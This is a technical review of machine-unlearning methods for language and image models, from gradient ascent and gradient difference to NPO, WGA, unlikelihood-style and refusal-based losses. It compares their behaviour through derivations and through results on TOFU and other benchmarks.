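They compared the methods on a small network that had learned a sine wave from the retained points and a constant value of 1.5 from the forget points. The table gives the largest distance between each network's output and the sine wave, as the median of 20 trials:

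| Passes | Ascent | Descent on retained points | Ascent and descent combined | Block and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.56 | 3.38 | 3.70 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 27.7 | 1.85 | 1.81 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 1,700 | 1.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |

A sine wave stays between −1 and 1, so a model with an error of 1,700 has not recovered it. The output also diverged at inputs far from any forget point. An error this large overstates the problem for language models, because the gradient grows with the error under squared error, the usual loss for fitting a curve, but levels off under cross-entropy.

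Another of their experiments favours ascent. They trained a network on handwritten zeros and ones in two colours. In the retained images each digit always had its own colour, and in the forget images the colours were swapped. A retrained network would classify by colour, which is easier to learn than shape. Plain ascent scored 0.50 on a test of colour recognition, no better than guessing, but ascent combined with descent on the retained images scored 1.00 after ten passes. A network that classifies by colour gets all the swapped images wrong, so in this case raising the forget loss moves the network towards the retrained model.

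### How well a retrained model does on the forget set

Forget sets are rarely like the swapped images. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, the retrained networks still classified more than 80 per cent of the missing images correctly. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, turn this into a general statement about forget sets that the operator picks at random from the training data. The retrained model has never seen these examples, so for that model they are no different from test examples. If n is the size of the forget set, then:

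```
probability that accuracy on the forget set and accuracy on test data differ by ε or more
    ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)
```

Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average of independent values falls far from its expected value. For 500 forgotten examples, the probability of a gap of ten percentage points or more is below 0.0001. For 100 examples, the upper limit on that probability is 0.27, and for ten it exceeds 1, so it gives no information about the gap.

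Suppose a classifier gets 100 per cent of its training images right and 93 per cent of its test images. Unlearning a large random forget set should lower its accuracy on that set to about 93 per cent, but ascent pushes it towards zero.

The lemma shows that a higher forget loss is not always better. It does not show that unlearning a random set is impossible without damaging the model, which is what Mavrothalassitis and colleagues conclude. The forget loss should rise somewhat, and an ascent run that ended at 93 per cent accuracy would satisfy the inequality. That would not be enough to show that the run had unlearned the set, because the lemma concerns only the average and not which images the model gets wrong.

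TOFU's forget sets contain whole authors, so their question-answer pairs are not independent random draws. The 400 pairs in the largest task behave more like 20 independent examples. The same reasoning still applies if forgotten authors are compared with other invented authors, because a retrained model should predict text about a forgotten author about as well as text about any author it has never seen.

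### A case where doing nothing is better

The lemma does not settle whether ascent at least starts in the right direction. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues answer this question for a form of logistic regression with an exact solution. Each example belongs to one group, and each group has its own weight w. The loss on an example is e^(−w), a simpler substitute for cross-entropy, and a penalty of λw²/2 keeps the weights finite. They study gradient difference, averaging the forget loss over the forget set and the retain loss over the retain set.

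The solution for each weight is W(c/λ), where W is the Lambert function, defined by W(z) · e^W(z) = z. It rises with c for positive c. The only difference between the three models is the value of c, which depends on how many examples the group has:

```
original model:        c = group's share of all the data
retrained model:       c = group's share of the retain set
gradient difference:   c = group's share of the retain set − its share of the forget set
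```

This illustration applies their formulas to an invented dataset of 1,000 examples, 100 of which the operator wants to remove, with λ = 0.01. Group A has 100 retained and 5 forgotten examples, and group B has 100 retained and 20 forgotten.

| Group | Original weight | Retrained weight | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.78 | 1.81 | 1.44 |
| B | 1.86 | 1.81 | falls without limit |

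Group A makes up 10.5 per cent of all the data but 11.1 per cent of the retain set, so retraining raises its weight slightly. Gradient difference lowers the weight instead, leaving it about ten times as far from the retrained value as it was before unlearning. The weight moves the wrong way from the first step, so stopping early doesn't help. The same reversal occurs in this dataset for any group where the forgotten examples number between 1 and 11 per cent of the retained ones.

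Group B has more than its share of forgotten examples, so its weight should fall. Gradient difference does lower it, but the weight passes the retrained value and keeps falling. Stopping at the right moment could get group B right while making group A worse. The unlimited fall is partly due to the exponential loss, whose gradient grows as w falls. With cross-entropy, the gradient levels off, and the penalty would stop the weight at about −8.9. Group A's weight would still move in the wrong direction, because the solution also rises with c under cross-entropy.

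If there is only one group, removing examples doesn't change the group's share, so the original and retrained models are identical and doing nothing would be perfect unlearning. But with gradient difference, the two averages cancel, which gives c = 0 and erases the weight.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues extend the analysis to groups whose inputs overlap, and find numerically that the range of harmful cases is typically wide. Their model is still very simple and fixes the balance between the two losses, but they argue that a similar counterexample can be constructed for any other balance.

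Training on the retain set afterwards may not repair the damage. One example uses a classifier with two weights and fourteen points in four clusters along a line: five negative points, four positive, one negative and four positive, in that order. The operator wants to forget two points from the last cluster. Ascent on those two cancels descent on the two that remain there, so the cluster no longer affects the training objective. The best boundary for gradient difference then gets the other ten points right and both remaining points of the last cluster wrong, while a retrained classifier would get eleven of the twelve retained points right. The worse boundary is a local minimum of the retain loss, so ordinary training from there doesn't lead back to the better one.

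### A hundred models against a hundred

These examples show that ascent can move away from the retrained model, but not how often it does. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested this on ResNet-9, a small image classifier, with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. To compare distributions instead of single networks, they applied each unlearning setting to 100 networks and trained another 100 without the forget set. For each image, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the two groups' distributions of the margin, which measures how far the correct class leads the others. Comparisons with 20 or 50 networks were too noisy, and the margins settled only above about 80 networks.

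They used nine forget sets of 10, 100 or 500 images. Three were random, and six contained images with a strong influence on the network's other predictions. They tried plain ascent with 35 combinations of learning rate and number of passes. They also tried 48 combinations for a method that alternates ascent with training on retained images. They reported every run, not only the best.

Most runs either barely changed the network or ruined it. When the forget set contained the most influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. When it contained random images, some ascent runs moved predictions on the forget set closer to those of the retrained networks, but made predictions considerably worse on validation images, which the networks had never trained on. The alternating method succeeded on one set of 100 images, 0.2 per cent of the data, without breaking the network, and used about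 a quarter of the computation needed for retraining.

Ascent did appear to work when the forget set was ten random images. Some runs came close to the retrained networks on those images and did little harm elsewhere. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this an illusion, because finding those runs requires choosing the learning rate and stopping time after comparing the results with the retrained networks. An operator who already had retrained networks wouldn't need ascent. These runs are still consistent with the earlier arguments. With ten examples, the lemma places almost no restriction on the forget accuracy, and a small forget set shares less with the rest of the data, so a short run can land near the target if its settings happen to be right.

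The choice of dataset can also make an unlearning method look successful when it isn't. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with many near-duplicates, the original and retrained networks were almost as similar on the forget set as on the retain set, even when the forget set was a tenth of the data. A method that barely changes the original network would therefore pass a test on MNIST.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets. Influential images were harder to unlearn, which fits this explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, and they describe their explanation of the influential-image result as an intuition. Ascent updates that never fade would also ruin many runs. The experiment shows more firmly that ascent rarely came near the retrained networks, even when two settings were tuned over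 a wide range on a small classifier with plain gradient steps.

### When the aim is to suppress

Defenders of ascent can reply that they aren't trying to match a retrained model. Someone who wants a model to stop giving instructions for a weapon doesn't mind if it predicts that text worse than a model that never saw it. Thudi and colleagues themselves say that whether unlearning has succeeded depends on what the user wants from it.

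*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* matches the aim of unlearning to the threat. For copyrighted text, where the danger is that an ordinary user gets the model to reproduce a passage, it considers suppressing the output enough. For private data, it asks for weaker internal traces. For hazardous knowledge, it requires equivalence to a retrained model, since an attacker with access to the weights may recover knowledge that was only suppressed in the output. That last requirement is debatable because equivalence doesn't guarantee safety. A model retrained without a dangerous document might still infer its contents from other documents.

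If the aim is suppression, most of the arguments that ascent fails to reverse training no longer matter. The operator doesn't need to return to earlier weights, so it makes no difference that ascent computes gradients at different weights from those used in training. The operator also doesn't need to know which of many well-fitting models retraining would have produced. The lemma about random forget sets matters less too, because the operator wants a very high forget loss. It still has some relevance for private data, since an unusually high loss can reveal what somebody tried to remove.

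The arguments about shared structure still apply when an operator wants suppression rather than a match with a retrained model, because the operator also wants the rest of the model to keep working. In group A of the regression example, the lower weight raises the loss on the 100 retained examples by about 40 per cent. In the four-cluster example, the classifier misclassifies two retained points because of the ascent term.

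This matters less when the unwanted material is distinct from the rest of the training data. A classifier that fails on a random selection of photographs but succeeds on similar ones must still remember the selected photographs to tell them apart. Instructions for making a weapon have their own vocabulary and subject, so a model could in principle do badly on the whole subject and lose little else. Plain ascent, however, does nothing to confine the damage to that subject.

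## Adding training on retained data

The usual way to limit the damage from ascent is to train on retained data at the same time. This slows the collapse and protects other text, but it generally sets no lower limit on the probability of a fact that appears only in the forget set.

### What a retain term adds to each step

Maini and colleagues give the standard form, gradient difference, which they credit to a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues. With g_f and g_r again standing for the loss gradients on the forget and retain sets, the objective and its update are:

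```
minimise over θ:   −(loss on the forget set) + (loss on the retain set)

θ ← θ + η · g_f − η · g_r
```

They draw one random retained example for each forget example to keep compute proportional to the size of the forget set. On TOFU's 1 per cent task, five passes therefore use at most 200 of the 3,960 retained pairs, so each step gives only a rough estimate of g_r.

For a small step, the two losses change by these amounts:

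```
loss on the forget set:   η · (g_f · g_f − g_r · g_f)
loss on the retain set:   η · (g_r · g_f − g_r · g_r)
```

The second term in each line is new. When the two gradients align, the retain term slows the forgetting. The retain term stops the retain loss from rising only if g_r · g_r is at least as large as g_r · g_f. A model that has just memorized the retained authors has a g_r close to zero, so the first steps are almost pure ascent. The retain term gets stronger only once the retained text has become less probable. Since the gradient on forgotten tokens doesn't shrink, the model may have to stay somewhat worse on the retained text for the two terms to balance.

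A variant replaces the retain loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's predictions on retained text and the current model's:

```
minimise over θ:   −(loss on the forget set) + KL(original ‖ current) on the retain set
```

The gradient of the KL term with respect to a token's logit is the token's current probability minus its original probability. This is zero for every token before the first step, so the KL term has no effect until the model's predictions change. An ordinary retain loss would keep training the model on text that the original model predicted badly, whereas the KL term only keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. The operator therefore has to keep a copy of the original model or store its predictions.

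### When a retain term restores a minimum

The following derivation applies the earlier formulas to a single context and is not a published result. Suppose that a context occurs in both sets. In the forget set, the next token is always y, while in retained text the next token follows a distribution q, which gives every token at least a tiny probability. The objective for this context is:

```
minimise:   log p(y) − L · [sum of q(v) · log p(v) over every token v]
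```

L is the strength of the retain term relative to the forget term in this context. It depends on the weights of the two losses and on how common the context is in each set. If the two averaged losses have equal weights, L = 5 means the context makes up five times as large a share of the retained text as of the forget set. In the KL variant, q is the original model's distribution, and the objective differs only by a constant.

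Collecting the terms in log p(y) gives:

```
minimise:   −(L · q(y) − 1) · log p(y) − L · [sum of q(v) · log p(v) over competitors v]
```

If L · q(y) is greater than 1, this is an ordinary cross-entropy loss with positive weights that add up to L − 1. Its minimum is where each probability is proportional to its weight:

```
p(y) = (L · q(y) − 1) / (L − 1)
p(v) = L · q(v) / (L − 1)        for each competitor v
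```

If L · q(y) is less than 1, the coefficient of log p(y) is positive, and the objective falls without limit as p(y) approaches zero. At exactly 1, the objective has a lower limit, but the model can approach it only by sending p(y) to zero. A minimum with p(y) above zero therefore exists only when L · q(y) exceeds 1. The table gives p(y) at that minimum:

| q(y) in retained text | L = 2 | L = 5 | L = 20 |
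|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.895 |
| 0.3 | no minimum | 0.125 | 0.263 |
| 0.1 | no minimum | no minimum | 0.053 |
| 0.001 | no minimum | no minimum | no minimum |

With L = 5, a token's probability settles at 0.125 if it is 0.3 in retained text, but keeps falling if it is 0.1. A model fitted to the retained text alone would give y a probability of q(y), so even a stable minimum makes the probability too low by (1 − q(y)) / (L − 1). However, the competing tokens keep the same proportions to one another as in retained text, which prevents the squeezing seen under plain ascent.

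When L is 1 or less, no context has such a minimum, however common y is in retained text. At L = 1, the terms in p(y) cancel, and the push on the target's logit stays constant at 1 − q(y). For a word like "of" after "the genre", q(y) might be 0.99, so the push is only 0.01. The objective still has no lowest value, but the word's probability falls so slowly that a short run would hardly affect it.

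For a fact found only in the forget set, such as the professions of one invented author's parents, q(y) is near zero. If q(y) were 0.001, the retain term would need a relative strength above 1,000 to create a minimum. At any ordinary strength, it barely reduces the push on the target token, so it protects other text without limiting how far the fact's probability falls. This is consistent with the weight growth *Stable Forgetting* measured under gradient difference.

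In a real network, different contexts share weights, so training on other authors could still indirectly limit how far a forgotten fact's probability falls. Yin and colleagues considered this possibility for gradient difference and noted that the forget and retain gradients can balance at an arbitrarily small forget probability, unless the retain gradient dominates below some level. They did not prove that it does, but assumed a floor on the forget probability and checked that assumption on trained models.

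### Collapse on TOFU

In Maini and colleagues' original TOFU experiments, gradient difference did better than plain ascent, but models still produced gibberish after only two passes, even with access to retained data. The KL variant had the same problem. After two passes, a Llama-2-7B model answered a question about an invented author's plans with a sentence that ended in "running running running".

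Gradient difference did more damage to text that more closely resembled the forget set. On the 5 per cent task, the overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the correct ones dropped sharply for the retained authors, less for real authors, and barely changed for general world facts. This fits the earlier argument that ascent does the most harm to text that shares wording and structure with the forgotten text.

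Under gradient difference, model utility first fell steeply while forget quality rose, then gradually recovered while forget quality declined. Maini and colleagues attribute this to an unstable balance between the two losses. A more specific explanation is that the retain term acts late, since g_r becomes large only after the first steps have worsened the model's performance on the retained text.

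Zhang and colleagues ran both variants for ten passes on Llama-2-7B-chat. Neither variant reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the tasks that remove 5 and 10 per cent of the data. With a retain loss added, forget quality rose and then fell to a tiny fraction of its peak, as it had under plain ascent. They also measured how far the model's predictions on the forget set moved from the original model's. On the 10 per cent task, this distance grew explosively with or without the retain loss, as one would expect if the retain loss doesn't limit forgetting.

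*NEKO at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Lai and Chen, 2025) later applied the KL variant to a model with 1 billion parameters for a shared task in unlearning, and found the same trade-off. Forgetting was effective, but preserving the model's usefulness was difficult.

The problem also occurs in image models. *UNO* reports that 49 steps of combined ascent and descent on a model that generates images of handwritten digits removed every other digit along with the digit 1.

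### Knowledge without fluency

A model trained with a retain term can keep much of its knowledge while its writing deteriorates. Singh and colleagues tested this with real facts about five little-known historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for ten passes to forget the answers to 100 questions, using five paraphrases of each question. For gradient difference, they weighted the forget and retain losses equally.

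They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every paraphrase of the question, with and without other questions and answers in the prompt. They measured fluency by the variety of two- and three-word sequences in the model's answers to general instructions. For the win rate, a language model compared those answers with the original model's, so 0.5 means equal quality.

| Measure | Original model | Plain ascent | Gradient difference |
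|---|---|---|---|
| Facts still recoverable (per cent) | 76 | 0 | 2 |
| Correct answers on related topics (per cent) | 60.1 | 0 | 46.8 |
| MMLU (per cent) | 59.6 | 23.4 | 57.5 |
| Variety of wording | 637 | 0 | 442 |
| Win rate | 0.50 | 0 | 0.22 |

The retain term clearly helped, since plain ascent left the model unusable. With gradient difference, the model lost only about two points on MMLU, but its win rate fell to 0.22, largely because it repeated single tokens. As with Mistral in the book experiment, the MMLU score did not reflect the loss of fluency, and Singh and colleagues advise against using MMLU to measure utility.

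Doubling the run from 200 to 400 steps reduced the win rate to 0.15, although the model had already forgotten nearly all the facts by step 200. The extra steps did little to make the forgetting permanent. The share of recoverable facts was 76 per cent before unlearning. Fine-tuning on unrelated facts raised it from 2 to 51 per cent after the shorter run and from 1 to 48 per cent after the longer one. Ascent had therefore suppressed many answers without removing the underlying knowledge.

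The damage was milder in a second experiment, which trained a Phi-3 model with 3.8 billion parameters to forget ten famous people. Gradient difference kept a win rate of 0.42, while plain ascent scored 0.01 even though its learning rate was less than an eighth of gradient difference's. But gradient difference also forgot less, as the model still answered 22 per cent of the direct questions correctly, compared with 79 per cent before unlearning. Gradient difference also used a much lower learning rate than in the history experiment, so the better win rate may reflect gentler training.

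### Results across model sizes

Yin and colleagues tested gradient difference on three sizes of Llama 3 model, using TOFU's 10 per cent task. They again compared the target token with its strongest competitor at the least certain position in each answer. The table converts their averages into ratios that show how many times as probable the competitor was:

| Parameters | After gradient difference | Retrained model |
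|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 | 55 |
| 3 billion | 4.7 | 65 |
| 8 billion | 226 | 138 |

The models with 1 and 3 billion parameters suppressed the forgotten answers less than retraining would have. The smallest model remained usable, with a utility of 0.47, slightly above the average of 0.44 for the fourteen methods compared. Its forget quality was still below 0.05, so it did not match the retrained model.

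At 8 billion parameters, the model overshot the retrained model's level and lost its general abilities. Its answers about real authors and world facts had an overlap of at most 0.09 with the correct ones. Yin and colleagues compared 42 combinations of method and model size, and only this one passed the retrained model's level.

They interpret the 8-billion-parameter result as a case where the retain term failed to keep the probabilities of the forgotten data from falling. The derivation allows for such a failure but doesn't explain why it happened only at this size. One checkpoint per size can't show that larger models are more fragile. The results for the two smaller models don't prove that the retain term created a stable minimum, because a run that stopped early could give the same ratios.

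### Smaller steps for the forget term

A cheap remedy is to make the ascent part of each step smaller than the descent part. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, multiply the forget gradient by a factor c between 0 and 1 to limit instability. Their full method also mixes random noise into the weights at each step. Without the noise, the update is:

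```
θ ← θ − η · g_r + c · η · g_f
```

If a context is equally common in both sets, this makes L equal to 1/c, so the condition for a minimum becomes q(y) > c. With c = 0.2, the model settles at a positive probability for every target token whose probability in retained text is above 0.2. Many grammatical words meet this condition, but few of the facts the operator wants to remove do. For a token that never occurs in that context in retained text, the forget term still pushes the logit down by c per unit of time once the probability is near zero. The factor therefore gives the operator more time to stop, but the objective still has no minimum.

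AdamW can weaken this remedy because it rescales gradients. Under plain ascent, multiplying the loss by 0.1 changes almost nothing, so the operator has to lower the learning rate instead. With a retain term, the factor changes the balance between the two gradients. But if the retain gradient g_r is close to zero at the start, AdamW scales the reduced ascent gradient back up, and the first steps can be nearly as long as before.

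Gradient surgery also changes the direction of the ascent step by removing the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient, so a sufficiently small step leaves the retain loss unchanged. This guarantee doesn't extend to large steps or to retained examples outside the current batch. In the experiments on handwritten digits, *UNO* found that the ascent version of this method was still prone to destroying the model's performance on the other digits and needed a small, carefully tuned learning rate.

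## Losses that stop pushing

A retain term barely weakens the push on a fact that appears only in the forget set. Most replacements for gradient ascent make the push itself fade as the target token's probability p approaches zero. Yin and colleagues call a loss token-saturating if the gradient on the target's logit stays below some function of p that goes to zero when p does. These losses slow or stop the runaway fall in p, but most of them aren't designed to bring p to the value a retrained model would give.

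### Ascent at a different speed

The simplest repair is the one in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which multiplies each token's ascent gradient by a power of p:

```
minimise:   p^α · log p        (with the weight p^α held fixed within each step)

push on the target logit = p^α · (1 − p)
```

With α = 5, which the paper uses for the two smaller TOFU tasks, the push is strongest at p = 0.83 and falls below 0.00001 by p = 0.1. In the two-token example, p would take 79 units of time to fall from 0.99 to 0.5, then about 13,000 more to reach 0.1. The training program must treat the weight as a constant. If it also differentiated the weight, the objective would have a minimum at p = e^(−1/α), or 0.82 for α = 5, so the model would hardly forget anything.

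NPO instead applies one weight to the whole answer. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The loss of Zhang and colleagues and its weight are:

```
loss = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

weight on the ascent gradient = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)
```

The weight starts at 1 and fades faster when β is larger. Once an answer is 10,000 times less probable, the weight is 0.02 with β = 0.5 but still 0.57 with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, r^β approaches 1 and the weight stays at 1, which is plain ascent. The loss has the same limit because log(1 + r^β) is close to log 2 + (β/2) · log r for small β, so the loss becomes a constant plus log r. In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, NPO's logits diverge logarithmically rather than linearly at any fixed β above zero.

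NPO applies one weight to the whole answer, and that weight can shrink before the model has unlearned every token. Suppose one token in a twenty-token answer falls to a probability of 10⁻⁶ while the other nineteen stay near 0.99. With β = 0.5, the weight drops to about 0.002 for all twenty, so NPO nearly stops lowering the probabilities of the nineteen tokens the model still predicts. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* therefore also tests a version that computes a separate weight for each token.

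The unlikelihood loss, which dates from 2020, is −log(1 − p). Its gradient on the logits is:

```
target y:              p
each competitor v:     −p · p(v) / (1 − p)
```

The push on the target token is proportional to its probability p, so it is strongest when the model is certain of the token and fades as p falls. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use this loss in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* to make wrong solutions to maths problems less probable, and warn that giving it a large weight can make gradients vanish or explode. A large weight scales the gradient up in proportion, but the loss itself keeps the gradient bounded at the logits. Each competitor's gradient is its probability p(v) times p/(1 − p), a factor that grows without limit as p approaches 1. Since the competitors' probabilities sum to 1 − p, p(v) can't exceed 1 − p, and no competitor's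 gradient can exceed p in size. The whole logit gradient is at most √2 · p long.

Yang proposes CE-U, which sets the target's probability to zero in the model's current predictions, rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1, and trains the model towards the result. The gradient on each logit is the token's current probability minus its desired one. For the target this is p, and for a competitor it is:

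```
p(v) − p(v) / (1 − p) = −p · p(v) / (1 − p)
```

These are exactly the unlikelihood gradients. Yang presents CE-U as a novel loss, but it makes the same updates as the older one.

Both gradients equal the ascent gradient multiplied by p/(1 − p). At a single position, WGA, NPO, unlikelihood and CE-U therefore all move the logits in the same direction as ascent and differ only in step size. If the steps are small, the competitors pass through the same probabilities as under ascent. In the four-token example, competitor A would again have a probability of about 0.97 by the time the target's had fallen to 0.002. Because these losses have gradients that shrink as the target becomes less likely, they can keep the model from reaching that point, but they don't spread the probability more evenly among the competitors along the way.

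The change of speed still makes training with these losses much easier to stop in time. With the unlikelihood loss in the two-token example, p takes 2.8 units of time to fall from 0.99 to 0.5 and 51.3 to fall from 0.5 to 0.01, the reverse of ascent's timing. It would need about 500,000 units to reach 10⁻⁶. The target's probability stays between 0.9 and 0.01, the range of plausible stopping points, for about 53 units, compared with 8 under ascent. Tokens that start at different probabilities also converge, so that after 20 units one that began at 0.9 and one that began at 0.999 are both near 0.03. But a retrained model might give one of them 0.9 and the other 0.01, and nearly equal probabilities can't match both.

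A fading push also lets a weak retain term create a minimum. With the unlikelihood loss in place of ascent, the earlier calculation for a context that occurs in both sets gives:

```
p(y) = L · q(y) / (1 + L)
```

Let q(y) be the token's probability in retained text and L the relative strength of the retain term. Unlikelihood loss combined with the retain term has a minimum for any positive L and q(y), whereas ascent with the retain term has one only if L · q(y) exceeds 1. With L = 5 and q(y) = 0.1, ascent pushes the token's probability towards zero, while unlikelihood loss brings it to about 0.083.

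### Losses that choose what comes next

Other losses specify where the removed probability should go. The inverted hinge loss of Cha and colleagues favours the strongest competitor, whose probability is p* below:

```
loss = 1 + p − p*

target y:                   p · (1 − p + p*)
strongest competitor:       −p* · (1 + p − p*)
any other token v:          p(v) · (p* − p)
```

Cha and colleagues print the last line with an extra −1 inside the brackets. This is an error, because the gradients over all the logits must add up to zero, and theirs don't. The corrected line agrees with their description of the loss, in which the scores of the other tokens fall once the strongest competitor has overtaken the target.

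The push on the target token weakens as its probability p falls, but the update as a whole doesn't. When p is near zero, the loss is about 1 − p*, where p* is the probability of the strongest competitor, so the loss keeps falling until that competitor has all the probability. The loss is bounded below by zero, so it can't diverge, but minimizing it makes the model certain of one wrong token.

JensUn, the method of Singh and colleagues, trains the model to answer "No idea". It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of two distributions from their midpoint and never exceeds log 2. If q is the current probability of the next refusal token, the loss and its gradients work out as:

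```
loss = ½ · [2 · log 2 + q · log q − (1 + q) · log(1 + q)]

refusal token:        −½ · q · (1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q)
original target y:     ½ · q · p · log((1 + q)/q)
```

These gradients are tiny when q is near zero, as it is before unlearning. Singh and colleagues consider this an advantage because the retain term's gradient also starts at zero, so the two can grow together. If the loss used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the refusal instead, the absolute values of its logit gradients would add up to nearly 2 on the first step, with no retain gradient to oppose them. In their plots, the model trained with that loss lost much of its answer quality early and never recovered it.

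JensUn trains the model's next-token predictions on the question followed by the preceding refusal tokens, rather than the original answer. It therefore directly lowers the probability of only the answer's first token. The probabilities of later answer tokens change indirectly, because the model uses the same weights to predict every token.

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, raise the entropy of the model's predictions and stop at a threshold. With H for the entropy at a position, V for the vocabulary size and τ for a fraction between 0 and 1:

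```
loss = max(0, τ · log V − H)

push on the target logit = p · (log p + H)     while H is below τ · log V
                         = 0                    otherwise
```

Below the threshold, this loss lowers the logits of tokens that are more probable than e^(−H) and raises the rest, so the gradient on the target's logit changes sign once the target's probability falls below e^(−H). Above the threshold, the gradient is exactly zero, whereas the gradients of NPO and the unlikelihood loss only approach zero.

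The threshold applies to entropy, not to the target's probability. With τ = 0.5 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the model must be as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 358 tokens. A model that gives the target a probability of 0.5 could meet the threshold if the remaining probability were spread widely enough. But a retrained model would miss the threshold wherever grammar makes the next word obvious.

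The table gives the push on the target's logit in a two-token vocabulary, where the other token serves as both the strongest alternative and the refusal token. It uses α = 5 for WGA, and β = 0.5 with an original probability of 0.99 for NPO. A negative value means the loss pushes the target's probability back up.

| Loss | Push on the target logit | p = 0.99 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
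| Plain ascent | 1 − p | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| WGA | p^α · (1 − p) | 0.0095 | 0.016 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| NPO | weight · (1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| Unlikelihood, CE-U | p | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Inverted hinge | p · (1 − p + p*) | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| JensUn | ½ · q · p · log((1 + q)/q) | 0.023 | 0.14 | 0.0035 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Clamped entropy | p · (log p + H), or 0 | 0.045 | 0 | −0.045 | −1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

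Every replacement removes ascent's steady push at low probabilities. Only the unlikelihood loss and CE-U also remove its slow start on memorised tokens.

### Results on TOFU

Most of the evidence for each method comes from the people who proposed it, who usually tuned it and ran the competing methods themselves. TOFU results on Llama-2-7B allow a rough comparison. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* reports forget quality as natural logarithms, which are converted here, and all its runs add a Kullback–Leibler term on retained data.

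| Method and source | Forget quality: 1% | 5% | 10% | Model utility: 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* | 0.58 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| WGA, same paper | 0.92 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| NPO, same paper | 0.27 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| CE-U, Yang | 0.16 | 0.002 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

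WGA kept model utility near its original 0.63 on all three tasks, while the ascent runs lost all of it on the two larger ones. This is good evidence that a fading weight prevents collapse. But WGA didn't bring the model close to the retrained one on the two larger tasks, where its forget quality was far below 0.05 and even lower than that of the collapsed ascent models. WGA did better with the smaller Phi-1.5 on the 5 per cent task, reaching a forget quality of 0.27. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* aims to erase as much as possible rather than to match retraining, and judges methods mainly by how much of an answer can still be extracted.

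Yang claims state-of-the-art results for CE-U, but the method passed the forget quality test only on the smallest task. Yang also used a different learning rate or number of training passes for each task. Utility stayed high even though unlearning used no retained data, but when asked where an invented author was born, one unlearned model only repeated the words "Honorable member".

Zhang and colleagues report much better results for NPO than *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* does. On Llama-2-7B-chat, only NPO and its variants reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the 5 per cent task, and only NPO with a retain loss kept both forget quality and utility high on the 10 per cent task. With the retain loss weighted by 5 and 12, this method also passed when forgetting 50 and 90 per cent of the data, with utility above 0.55. They tuned those weights, and their main comparison shows each method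 at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. An operator without a retrained model couldn't choose a checkpoint that way, but the choice matters less for NPO than for ascent because NPO's scores level off.

On the 10 per cent task, forget quality rose as Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2, then fell as they raised it to 5. They suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence structure while NPO removes the facts. The formula for p(y) is consistent with this, because a word that is common in retained text stays near its normal probability, while the probability of a fact with q(y) near zero can still fall.

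### Results on other benchmarks

Cha and colleagues tested the inverted hinge loss on GPT-Neo models, which they made forget 32 passages of 200 tokens from the training data. They stopped each run once the model reproduced the passages no better than text it had never seen, a rule that needs no retrained model. The table gives perplexity on a general collection of text, with all the weights trainable:

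| Parameters | Before | Plain ascent | Gradient difference | Inverted hinge with retain term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 17.8 | 577.8 | 54.2 | 18.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.5 | 15.8 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.4 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 10.7 |

Gradient difference is the fair comparison because it also trains on retained data. The hinge loss was clearly better for the smallest and largest models, but gave no benefit at 1.3 billion parameters. Cha and colleagues found that it could also overshoot. On TOFU's 10 per cent task, their full method, which adds specially initialised adapters, sometimes raised Llama-2-7B's forget quality to its maximum and then lowered it.

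Singh and colleagues' benchmark of little-known historical facts tests knowledge from pretraining, so it measures suppression rather than similarity to a retrained model. JensUn left none of the facts recoverable, and its answers were nearly as good as the original model's, with a win rate of 0.48. NPO left 6 per cent recoverable, with a win rate of 0.27. Training towards the refusal with the Kullback–Leibler divergence left 1 per cent recoverable, with a win rate of 0.36. The Kullback–Leibler loss is also bounded below and its push on the original target also fades, so JensUn's gentler start is a more likely reason for its better answers than these two properties alone.

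JensUn was less thorough when used to make Phi-3 forget ten famous people. For 6 per cent of the direct questions and 16 per cent of the fill-in-the-blank questions, the model still answered at least one version. With twenty people, these shares rose to 17 and 20 per cent.

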